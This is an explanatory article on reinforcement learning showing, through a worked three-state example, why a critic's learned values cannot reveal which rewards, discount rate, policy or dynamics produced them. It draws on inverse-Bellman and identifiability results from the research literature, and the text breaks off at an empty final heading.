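# Why a learned value function does not reveal which rewards produced it

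## What does a critic store, and what would it mean to trace a value to its source?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many such agents contain a critic, a learned function that takes the agent's current situation and returns one number, an estimate of how much reward the agent will receive from then on. The learning algorithm uses these estimates to distinguish good actions from bad ones long before any reward arrives.

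Tracing a high value in a critic to its source means finding out whether the situation itself yields a high reward or only leads to another situation that does. The critic's values alone don't show which, because many different combinations of rewards and circumstances produce exactly the same values.

### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. After the agent acts, the environment moves it to a next state. The dynamics, P, give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function, r, assigns each state a number, positive, negative or zero, which the agent receives for being there. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward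 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead.

The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount rate together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Most of what follows needs only an example with three states. A leads to B, B leads to C, and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends after C. Only C gives a reward, which is 10, and the discount rate is 0.9.

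The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy. Nothing in the chain is random, so the sums are easy. C is worth 10. B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. There is also a shortcut to A's value, which skips C altogether: take A's own reward, 0, and add 0.9 times the value of B. The general form of the shortcut is the Bellman equation,

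V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s')],

where s' is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states. Once the rewards, discount rate, policy and dynamics are fixed, only one set of values satisfies this equation in every state.

An action value, Q(s,a), is the same discounted sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose A offered a second action that ended the episode immediately. Moving to B would have an action value of 8.1, and stopping would have a value of 0. A policy that picked each action half the time would give A a state value of 4.05, the average of the two. A state's value therefore depends on the policy. Averaging the transition probabilities over the policy's actions gives P_π, the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy.

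Textbooks differ on when the reward arrives. In their survey *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) count the reward of the state the agent is about to enter. With that convention, the same chain has the values 9, 10 and 0. The choice makes no substantive difference, but readers need to check it before comparing numbers from two texts. Here, the agent receives a state's reward while it is in that state.

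### How temporal-difference learning fills in the numbers

The arithmetic above used full knowledge of the chain. A critic usually has to get there from experience, and a standard way of training one is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each time the agent moves from s to s', the algorithm changes the stored value of s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the difference between a new estimate for s and the old one. The new estimate is the reward in s plus the discounted current estimate for the next state.

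The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Twenty-five minutes later, the driver is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25, for a total of 50. A TD learner moves the first estimate from 30 toward 50 without waiting for the car to get home. Correcting one guess using a later one is called bootstrapping. In the 1988 paper that set out TD methods in general form, Sutton cited Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an earlier example. It used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to modify the first evaluation.

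In the three-state chain, with every value starting at 0 and a step size of one half, TD learning produces these numbers:

| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Value spreads backward from C, whose value starts to rise in the first episode, to B in the second and A in the third. Each update to A uses only A's own reward, A's old value and B's current value, never the reward in C. In the third episode B's value is 2.25, and the update to A would be the same if that 2.25 had come from a reward in B. The algorithm adds up the inputs and overwrites A's old value with the result, but does not record what the inputs were.

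*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a value function as replacing individual rewards with the reward-to-go, the total still to come. Carvalho and colleagues call this caching. A cache stores the answer to one query so the agent doesn't have to work it out each time, but it doesn't store the answers to other queries. A critic stores how much reward lies ahead, but not which states that reward will come from.

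The loss shows up as soon as a reward changes. Suppose C stops giving a reward after training. All three true values drop to 0, but the critic still stores 8.1, 9 and 10, and nothing in A's entry marks it as dependent on C. The agent has to walk the chain again, and the correction spreads at the same pace as the original learning. With TD learning, A's entry does not change until the third episode. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* ties this property to habits in animals and people, which can persist after the reward behind them has lost its worth.

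### Three meanings of "source"

"Where did A's 8.1 come from?" can be a question about the reward function, about contributions, or about training.

If tracing a value to its source is a question about the reward function, the question is which rewards were in force when the critic learned its values. For the chain, those rewards are 0 in A, 0 in B and 10 in C. This answer describes the whole task, so it would be the same if the question had been about B.

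Taken as a question about contributions, it asks how much of A's value derives from the reward in each state. This needs more than the reward function, since it also matters how often the agent gets to each state and how long it takes. The formula comes straight out of the Bellman equation. Write V and r as columns of numbers, one entry per state, so that V = r + γP_π V. Now substitute the right-hand side for the V that appears in it, and keep going:

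V = r + γP_π r + γ²P_π² r + … = (I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …) r.

Here I is the identity matrix, and each further term covers the rewards one step later. *Reward Bases* does the same rebracketing and gives the sum in brackets the letter M. The series adds up to M = (I − γP_π)^(-1), so

V_i = Σ_j M_ij r_j.

The reward in state j therefore contributes M_ij r_j to the value of state i. If this contribution is nonzero, state j and its reward are a reward source for state i.

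The matrix M goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, and its usual name is the successor representation. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, read each entry M_ij as an expected discounted count of visits: how many times an agent that starts in i will be in j, with later visits counting for less. Probability theory had a close relative already, the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain, as *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. For the running example M looks like this:

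| Start in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the first row by the rewards 0, 0 and 10 gives contributions of 0, 0 and 8.1, so all of A's value comes from C. If B also gave a reward of 2, it would contribute 1.8 and A's value would be 9.9. Entries can be larger than 1 when the agent returns to a state. For example, a state that leads only to itself has an entry for itself of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

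The formula holds the policy fixed. Raising the reward in C by 1 raises A's value by 0.81, provided the agent keeps behaving as before. If the new reward changes the agent's behavior, P_π changes, and so does M.

A critic stores only the finished sums, not M or r. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) examined how this affects attempts to explain an agent's choices, and described the value function as a bottleneck on information. In their example, an undiscounted task, two routes from the start both lead to a final reward of 2. Both opening moves have an action value of 2, so the value of the start does not reveal which route the agent will take. Their remedy is to keep a second table during training, updated in step with the action values, that counts visits instead of adding up rewards. They prove that if both tables start at zero, the visit counts multiplied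 by the rewards match the stored action values after every update. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, whose weights start at random, though they found that the method still worked well there. In both cases, someone has to set up the second table before training, because it cannot be worked out from the values afterwards.

The remaining meaning of "source" is the training experiences that produced the number. With a step size of 1, TD learning needs three episodes for the chain. The first writes 10 into C, the second writes 9 into B and the third writes 8.1 into A. A Monte Carlo method, which waits for the end of the episode and then moves each state's value toward the total reward that followed it, would write all three numbers in the first episode. The critics, rewards and contributions are the same in both cases, but the training histories differ. Someone might also have copied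 the numbers from another critic, in which case none of this agent's experiences produced them.

The amount each state's reward contributes to a value can differ between the real dynamics and the dynamics implied by the training data. Yau and colleagues trained two agents to play blackjack, one of them well and the other on a small, fixed store of past hands. In the poorly trained agent, the visit table gave extra weight to going bust after taking another card, and the agent stopped drawing too early. Its values reflected the futures in its training data, which differed from those of the actual game. A person tracing a value should say which dynamics they mean.

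### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7, 10 and 0, or −5 and 15. A quantity is identifiable if the available information would determine it uniquely, assuming that information were exact and complete. Here the sum is identifiable because we were told it, but the two numbers are not. The identified set contains every candidate consistent with the information, which in this case is every pair that adds up to 10.

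Further information can narrow down which two numbers produced a sum of 10. If both are whole and neither is negative, eleven ordered pairs remain. If the first is also 4 larger than the second, the only possible pair is 7 and 3, so the terms can be identified.

Ambiguity that remains with unlimited data is different from uncertainty caused by too little data. Suppose two parcels sit together on an unreliable scale, which reads 9.8, then 10.3, then 9.9. With enough readings we can estimate the total weight as precisely as we like, but we still can't work out how much of it is in the left-hand parcel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction for reward functions. It calls a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well even in the limit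 of infinite data. To measure the ambiguity, it groups together all reward functions that would generate the same data. A learner can then find the right group but can't use that data to choose among the functions in it.

They add that this ambiguity is often harmless. If every candidate in the group leads to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one is true. A courier who charges by total weight doesn't need to know what each parcel weighs. Likewise, an agent that only needs to know that B is worth more than A doesn't need to know where either value came from. The ambiguity does matter to someone who wants to know where a value came from.

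Most of the work by Skalse and colleagues concerns evidence other than a critic's values, such as demonstrations and comparisons between behaviours. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers rewards from an agent's behaviour.

For a critic, each candidate explanation combines a reward function, a discount rate, a policy and dynamics. The identified set contains every combination that reproduces the critic's values exactly and is consistent with the available information. Further training under the same conditions brings A's entry closer to 8.1 but rules out none of the combinations that yield exactly 8.1. Knowledge from outside the critic can rule some out. For example, someone who knows the environment, the policy and the discount rate can solve the Bellman equation for the reward. The value's source may still be unknown in another sense. A full description of the chain, including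 its rewards, determines every contribution to A's value but not whether the critic learned that value over many episodes or received it as a copy.

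## How can different rewards, discount rates, policies and environments give the same values?

The Bellman equation turns rewards into values, but it also runs in reverse. Moving the discounted future to the other side gives a formula for the reward:

r(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

or, for all states at once, r = V − γP_π V = (I − γP_π)V. This is the inverse Bellman operator. It accepts any list of values, any discount rate below 1 and any transition probabilities P_π, and it always returns a reward function. An agent that faced those rewards, with that discount rate and those transitions, would have exactly the values that went in. So whatever discount rate, policy and dynamics we assume, some reward function explains the critic perfectly.

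### Why the reverse formula always works

V satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward, r = V − γP_π V, because r + γP_π V = V. When γ is below 1, V is the only solution, so it gives the true values. To see this, suppose W also satisfies the equation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives D = γP_π D, where D = V − W. Let d be the size of D's largest entry, ignoring signs. Each entry of P_π D is an average of entries of D, with the end of the episode counting as 0, so none is larger than d in size. Hence d ≤ γd, which means d = 0 and W = V. If γ is exactly 1, the argument also requires that the episode eventually ends from every state, as it does in the chain.

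The proof holds even if the values did not come from training. If A, B and C are assigned the values 3, −7 and 42, then with the chain's transitions and a discount rate of 0.9, the formula gives rewards of 9.3, −44.8 and 42, which produce exactly those values. Similarly, the outputs of an untrained neural network with random weights are the exact values of some reward function. Because a perfect fit exists for any set of values, finding one is no evidence that an explanation is right. Skalse and Abate (2024) note the same for action values in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where any Q-function corresponds to some reward function.

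The values do rule out some rewards. C has the highest value in the chain, so whatever follows C is worth at most 10 on average, and less than 10 after discounting. C's own reward must be positive to make up the difference. If A, B and C are the only states, similar reasoning puts C's reward above 0 and no higher than 10, B's between −1 and 9, and A's between −1.9 and 8.1. Every combination strictly inside these limits is possible, given a discount rate close enough to 1 and suitable transitions. C's reward could therefore be tiny, and the rewards in A and B could be positive, negative or zero.

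### Six explanations of 8.1, 9 and 10

Each row of this table reproduces the critic's three values exactly. The last three columns use the matrix M to split A's value of 8.1 into the contributions of the three states.

| Explanation | Discount rate | Transitions | Rewards in A, B, C | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed prize | 0.9 | A → B → C | 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
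| Immediate rewards | 0 | any | 8.1, 9, 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | A → B → C | 3.6, 4, 10 | 3.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cost of moving | 1 | A → B → C | −0.9, −1, 10 | −0.9 | −1 | 10 |
| Risk of ending | 1 | A → B → C, with a 10% chance at A and at B that the episode ends early | 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Jump | 0.9 | A → C, B → C | −0.9, 0, 10 | −0.9 | 0 | 9 |

We set up the example with a delayed prize, but a critic trained on any of the other five setups would learn the same values. C accounts for none of A's value if the rewards are immediate, and for more than all of it if moving gives a negative reward.

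Four of the explanations lie on one continuous path. If the transitions stay A → B → C while the discount rate γ goes from 0 to 1, A's own reward is 8.1 − 9γ, B contributes 9γ − 10γ² to A's value, and C contributes 10γ². These terms add up to 8.1 for every γ, so the critic's values don't start to look wrong anywhere on the path. When γ is 0.45, half of A's value comes from A itself, a quarter from B and a quarter from C.

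The rewards that fit a set of values depend on the transitions as well as the discount rate. Suppose the agent returns to A after C and circles forever, with a discount rate of 0.9. A reward of 2.71 in C, and nothing elsewhere, gives C a value of 2.71 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 10, and gives B and A values of 9 and 8.1. Someone who correctly guesses that C is the only source of reward, but doesn't know the transitions, could still be wrong about the reward's size by a factor of almost four.

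#### Discounting and the risk of ending

The delayed prize and the risk of ending have the same rewards and contributions, and differ only in what the factor of 0.9 represents. Under the delayed prize, every agent that starts in A collects a reward of 10 two steps later, and the discount rate reduces its value to 8.1. Under the risk of ending, the agent counts future rewards in full, but only 81 agents in 100 reach C.

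Discounting and the chance that a task ends are interchangeable because the discount rate γ and the policy's transition matrix P_π enter the Bellman equation only as a product. A discount rate of γ in a task that never ends gives the same values as no discounting in a task that continues after each step with probability γ. The two can also be combined. For example, a discount rate of 0.95 with a continuation probability of about 94.7% gives the same values as a discount rate of 0.9 in a task that never ends.

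An observer who counted arrivals at C would quickly be able to tell which explanation was right. The explanations also differ on whether a safety measure would help. Removing the risk of an early end would raise A's value from 8.1 to 10 in one world but would not change it in the other, where no such risk exists.

A penalty for moving can also lower values by the same amount as discounting. The penalty of 0.9 in A is a tenth of B's value, and the penalty of 1 in B is a tenth of C's. A discount rate of 0.9 would have subtracted the same amounts. An agent that discounts future rewards can therefore have the same critic as one that doesn't discount but is penalized for each step.

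#### When the value function is the reward

At a discount rate of 0, the Bellman equation reduces to r = V, so each state's value is just its immediate reward. Any critic's values can be explained this way, however complicated the task it was trained on. The explanation requires no assumptions about the policy or the dynamics, since neither affects the values at this discount rate.

Something close to this example occurs in practice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour tacitly assume a myopic agent, one that picks each action for its immediate reward. If such a method is applied to an agent that plans ahead, it counts the value of later states as reward for the present action.

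### How large is the set of explanations?

In the chain, each state can lead to A, B, C or the end of the episode. These four probabilities add up to 1, so each state has three free numbers, which makes nine in all. The discount rate and the three rewards bring the total to 13 unknowns. The critic's values give three equations, one per state, so the set of solutions has ten dimensions. This count is exact because the inverse Bellman operator gives one reward function for each choice of transition probabilities and discount rate.

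For n states, the identified set has n² + 1 dimensions. A critic with 100 states therefore stores 100 values but leaves 10,001 free dimensions. The gap widens as states are added, because the number of values grows linearly with the number of states while the number of possible transitions grows quadratically.

Separating the policy from the dynamics makes the set larger still, since different combinations of the two can give the same P_π. With two actions in each state, the chain has 18 free numbers for the dynamics, three for the policy and one for the discount rate, or 22 in total. Rewards that depend on the next state add another kind of freedom, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. If a move leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 1 for arriving at either state gives the same expected reward as 2 for arriving at B and nothing for C, so the value function is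 the same in both cases.

#### Does it help to assume that the agent behaves sensibly?

So far the policy has been arbitrary. Someone might object that real agents learn policies that suit their rewards, so we could rule out any explanation that pairs a reward function with a policy that does badly under it. Perhaps that would eliminate most of the rival explanations.

How much this helps depends on what determines the rewards. It helps somewhat if they depend only on the state. Suppose A offers two moves, one to B and one straight to C. An optimal agent, one whose policy has the highest possible value in every state, will then jump to C unless its discount rate is 0. With rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and a discount rate of 0.9, A would be worth 9. The observed 8.1 therefore rules out the delayed prize but is compatible with the agent jumping to C.

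If rewards can also depend on the action, the assumption rules out nothing in the setting that Cao and colleagues study. Their agents receive a small bonus for keeping their choices random, weighted by a number λ, so they favor better actions without always picking the best one. The technical name is entropy regularization. Fix the dynamics, the discount rate and any policy that gives every action some probability. Then choose any values v at all. The reward

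r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a]

makes v the correct values and π the optimal policy, both at once. The last two terms are the inverse Bellman operator again, applied to each action separately. The term with the logarithm adjusts the rewards so that the agent wants to act as it does.

Suppose an agent in A tosses a fair coin to choose between moving to B, which is worth 9, and ending the episode. With λ = 1, a discount rate of 0.9 and the usual values, the formula gives a reward of −0.69 for moving and 7.41 for stopping. These rewards make the two actions equally good, so the coin toss is optimal and A is worth 8.1.

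Cao and colleagues use this result to show how little behaviour reveals about rewards. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk entries, but a policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n are free, and they are the values of the states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same description, with one compatible reward function for every function of the states.

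Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, but it lowers each state's value by Φ(s). A critic therefore contains exactly the information about the reward that the policy lacks, but it doesn't contain all the information in the policy.

### Different environments with the same values

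Reinforcement learning researchers have studied how part of this ambiguity can be useful. An agent that plans ahead needs a model, which consists of a reward function and the dynamics, but modeling every detail takes a lot of resources. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked which details a planner can safely get wrong.

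The definition of value equivalence uses Bellman updates. Given a policy π, a model maps any function v of the states to r + γP_π v. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in the set. As the set grows, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true model remains.

This test is stricter than one based on a critic, because a critic supplies only the value function of one policy. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), defines a test closer to the critic's case. Two models are properly value equivalent if they give the same values for every policy in a chosen set. Even when the set contains all policies, different models can generally still give the same values. For example, if a robot's camera picks up a wallpaper pattern that has no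 bearing on reward, a model can have the pattern change in any way without affecting the values.

None of this is a problem for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives every policy the same values as the real environment does, then an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also argue that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in effect trains its internal model toward this kind of equivalence, so the model can be good enough to win with even if it describes the game poorly.

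*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze with no randomness and a reward of 1 at the goal. The optimal value of each square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal along the shortest path. With a discount rate of 0.9, a square two steps away has a value of 0.81, whether it lies to the north, to the south or behind a wall. Because the critic stores only distances, actions that lead to two different squares, each three steps from the goal, have the same value, and the values can't show which square comes next. A different maze with those two destinations swapped would have an identical critic.

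That example relies on ties. Letcher and colleagues prove that when no two states tie in this way, an observer can work out each next state from the action values if they know the rewards, the policy and the discount rate, and know that nothing in the environment is random. Our chain meets these conditions. With a reward of 0 in A and a discount rate of 0.9, the next state must be worth 9, and B is the only state with that value.

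If transitions can be random, the environment is ambiguous again, even when no two states have the same value. The states that follow A now have to be worth 9 on average. A could always lead to B, or it could lead to C 90% of the time and end the episode the other 10%. A's value comes from C in both environments, but the agent passes through B only in the first. When states can have the same value, the source of A's value can change too. If a state D also gives 10 and ends the episode, B can lead to either C or D without changing any values, and all of A's 8.1 comes from whichever one B leads to.

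#### When the differences start to matter

Rival explanations agree about the critic, but they disagree about what would happen if something changed. Suppose that someone closes the way from B to C, so that the episode ends after B, and that the agent otherwise behaves as before. A's true value then depends on which explanation was right:

| Explanation | A's value before | A's value after |
|---|---|---|
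| Delayed prize | 8.1 | 0 |
| Immediate rewards | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Mixture | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Cost of moving | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Risk of ending | 8.1 | 0 |
| Jump | 8.1 | 8.1 |

This problem also arises in economics. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, in which he warned that patterns in people's past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people adapt to it. To predict how they will adapt, an economist has to know their actual goals, and a reward function that merely fits the old data isn't enough.

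Skalse and Abate prove that, for rewards inferred from behaviour, if the new environment's dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, the rewards that fit the old data can be as far apart in the new environment as the measure of distance allows. Changing the discount rate has the same effect, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

The result about dynamics depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. In the chain, A never leads directly to C, so the reward for that move could be a million or minus a million without affecting the training data. The reward would matter if the environment changed so that A could lead directly to C. Rewards that depend only on the state, as in the table, don't allow this extreme freedom. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to anything that can be computed from action values, including a critic.

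### One reward or several?

Designers often train an agent on the sum of several rewards. They commonly add an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, to the task reward. The critic learns the value of the total, so its estimate for a state doesn't show how much of the value comes from the task and how much from the bonus.

We can't tell how much of a value function comes from the task reward and how much from a bonus, even if we know the total reward, the policy, the dynamics and the discount rate. Values add up in the same way as rewards, so V = V_task + V_bonus. We can choose any numbers for V_task, subtract them from V to get V_bonus, and apply the inverse Bellman operator to each. This gives a task reward and a bonus that add up to the known total reward in every state.

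In the chain, C's reward of 10 might consist of 6 for the task and 4 for novelty, in which case the task contributes 4.86 to A's value and novelty contributes 3.24. The split could equally be 1 and 9. If we know that neither part is ever negative, both must be 0 in A and B, but C's 10 can still be split in any proportion. Without that knowledge, A might give a task reward of 5 and a penalty of 5 that cancels it. Each extra reward channel adds as many free dimensions as there are states.

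The split between task reward and exploration bonus matters because exploration bonuses usually fade as states become familiar. If C's value came mainly from its novelty, it will fall even though the task hasn't changed. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the critic a separate output for each reward channel, but the parts can't be recovered from their sum alone.

### An impossibility theorem that relies on ties

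Yau and colleagues wanted to explain an agent's choice by the future it expects. According to their theorem, if a Markov decision process has more than one optimal policy, nobody can recover that expected future from the agent's values after training.

The proof is the earlier example, in which one route goes up, the other goes down, and both lead to a reward of 2. The values therefore don't show which route the agent plans to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that it won't work to train a second system to predict an agent's behaviour from how earlier agents with similar values behaved.

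The example is sound, but it depends on the two opening moves having equal value. If the reward at the end of the upper route were 2.1, the opening moves would be worth 2.1 and 2. An agent that takes the better move would go up, and anyone with a map of the environment could trace its route from there.

Ties between optimal actions do not always make the future ambiguous, either. If a machine has two buttons that do exactly the same thing, pressing either is optimal, so there are many optimal policies, but they all lead to the same future. The theorem as worded also covers this case, and is wrong about it. The proof does show that no method can recover the expected future from values in every environment, even for someone who knows the dynamics, the rewards and the discount rate and lacks only the policy. This limit is why the paper turns to recording visits during training.

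Yau and colleagues' argument doesn't show that values are ambiguous where there are no ties. It therefore doesn't apply to the chain, which has one action in each state and so only one policy. Yet the six explanations of the chain's values still exist. To show that a critic's values don't reveal the rewards behind them, we need the inverse Bellman operator, which works for any values.

### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

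More than one theory always fits the data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference seems to work for the chain, where the values 8.1, 9 and 10 rise by the same ratio at each step. The delayed prize explains this pattern with two numbers, a reward of 10 and a discount rate of 0.9. Immediate rewards need three separate numbers, and the constant ratio between them would be a coincidence. Most people would correctly guess that the values came from the delayed prize.

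Still, the version with a risk of ending also needs only two numbers, a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of ending, and so does the endless circle with its reward of 2.71. Simplicity may count against some of the rival explanations, but it leaves more than one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a more general difficulty in a related problem. They asked whether an observer who knows what a person does in every situation could work out what the person wants. Because people make mistakes, the observer has to infer both a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, a person who always loses at chess might want to win but choose moves badly, or might want to lose and choose moves well for that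 goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity could identify the right pair of planner and reward, measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They built three absurd pairs that all reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In the second, the person is rewarded for following the script and considers only the immediate reward. In the third, the person is penalised for following the script and always chooses the worst available action. In any reasonable programming language, the program for each pair is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity barely helps distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

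The greedy pair closely resembles a critic with a discount rate of 0, and the same proof applies. We can take the shortest program that specifies some complete explanation of a critic and add a short routine that solves the Bellman equation and relabels the resulting values as rewards, with a discount rate of 0. The new program specifies the immediate-rewards explanation and is longer than the original only by the length of the routine, which doesn't depend on how complicated the task is. For a critic with millions of weights, defining the reward as the critic's output adds very little to the program's length.

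The absurd pairs are nearly the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than they are, which they only conjecture. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that judgements of rationality vary between people and cultures, and that centuries of effort haven't produced a simple theory. These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complex, but weaker reasons to think that it is more complex than the shortest program for human behaviour, which must also be enormous. The same construction would also yield absurd laws of physics, such as a law that simply lists every event in history, and physicists don't regard that as a reason to give up on simplicity. The true explanation of a critic could well be the shortest one. The carried-over proof shows only that it is never much shorter than the explanation that uses immediate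 rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is also about behaviour, and two features of it don't transfer to critics. First, reversing the signs doesn't preserve a critic's values. If every reward changes sign while the transitions and the discount rate stay the same, every value changes sign too, and the critic would show −8.1, −9 and −10. Second, their pairs fit everything the person would ever do, so watching for longer or in more environments doesn't help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that draws on their paper, makes the general point that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions. Rival explanations of a critic give the same values but make different predictions about how often the agent reaches C, what it collects there and what happens when a path closes, so further evidence can help tell them apart. Nobody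 can look up a person's planner, but its counterparts for a critic are the discount rate, the policy and the dynamics, which are mostly things that an engineer chose, usually including the discount rate in the training code, or can measure.

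## What can be recovered if the environment, the policy and the discount rate are known?

An engineer who trained a critic usually knows its discount rate and can run the policy and, in a simulation, the environment. Every term on the right-hand side of the inverse Bellman operator, r = V − γP_π V, is then fixed, so exactly one reward function produces the critic's values.

C is the last state in the chain, so its reward equals its value, 10. B's reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and A's is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. This leaves only one of the six explanations of these values, the delayed prize. The matrix M, which depends only on the transitions and the discount rate, then shows that all of A's value comes from C.

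The calculation uses only P_π, the probabilities of moving from state to state, so an observer who can't see the agent's actions can estimate it by counting moves. To find B's reward, we need the value of B and the values of the states that can come directly after it, but nothing about the rest of the environment. We can therefore check whether one position in a large game is rewarding in itself without analyzing the whole game. Splitting the position's value into contributions takes more work, because M covers everything that can happen later.

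### What the average over actions hides

So far each state has had one reward. If the reward also depends on the action, the operator returns the average over the actions that the policy takes. Suppose two roads lead from A to B, and the agent picks each half the time. One gives a reward of 5 and the other gives a reward of -5. The average is 0, so A is worth 8.1, just as it would be if both rewards were 0. A critic that learns only state values would therefore learn the same values in both cases.

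This does not affect the tracing of contributions under the current policy, because A itself contributes 0 on average in both cases. It matters once the agent changes its behaviour. Always taking the better road would raise A's value to 13.1 in the first case and leave it at 8.1 in the second.

If the critic stores action values, these differ between the two reward functions. The action values are 13.1 and 3.1 when the rewards for the two roads are 5 and −5, and both are 8.1 when the rewards are zero. Subtracting the discounted value of B (8.1) from each action value gives the reward for that road.

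### A one-to-one match between action values and rewards

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, built a training method on this subtraction. Their aim was to imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations. Earlier methods often trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single action-value function and derives both from it. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), and the reward is

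r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

Garg and colleagues call this the inverse soft Bellman operator. "Soft" means the values include a bonus for random choices, the entropy regularization of the previous section with λ = 1. They prove that for a fixed policy the operator is a bijection, so action-value functions and reward functions correspond one to one. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove the same for action values without the bonus.

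To recover rewards from a critic, one has to know exactly which sum it was trained to estimate. If neither road from A gives a reward and the agent receives an entropy bonus for choosing between them by coin toss, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69, and A has a soft value of 8.79. Applying the ordinary operator to the soft values would then assign A a reward of 0.69 that the environment never gives.

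The bijection also doesn't guarantee that training finds the right action values in the first place. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, examines what IQ-Learn's objective leaves undetermined. Apart from scaling, the objective adds up the rewards along the expert's path, subtracts the value of the starting state, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. Now add any number c(s) to all the action values in state s. The policy stays the same, because every action in the state gains equally. The reward in s rises by c(s) and falls by γ times the average c of the next state. Along the chain, the discounted changes are

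[c(A) − 0.9c(B)] + [0.9c(B) − 0.81c(C)] + 0.81c(C) = c(A).

The value of the starting state also rises by c(A), and the two changes cancel. The demonstrations therefore do not constrain c, and the penalty alone determines it. Kang says the result reflects the penalty and does not identify the true reward. Accordingly, the econirl documentation page *IRL Identification Boundaries* warns against presenting IQ-Learn's reward as uniquely identified.

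The chain is an extreme case because each state has only one action, so an expert's demonstrations contain no information about what it wants. A penalty on squared rewards would set the rewards in A, B and C all to 0. The penalty can work better in richer tasks. Garg and colleagues found a high positive correlation between the recovered and true rewards on their benchmarks. Hejna and Sadigh, who train action values on people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, also need a penalty, because adding a constant to every reward shifts the action values without changing the preferences between equally long recordings.

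TD learning doesn't leave a critic's values free in this way, because its updates contain the actual rewards. Adding 5 to B's value would produce TD errors in A and B until training removed the addition. The inverse operator is the same in both cases, but only the TD critic's values contain information about the size of the rewards.

### Which sources of information reveal the most?

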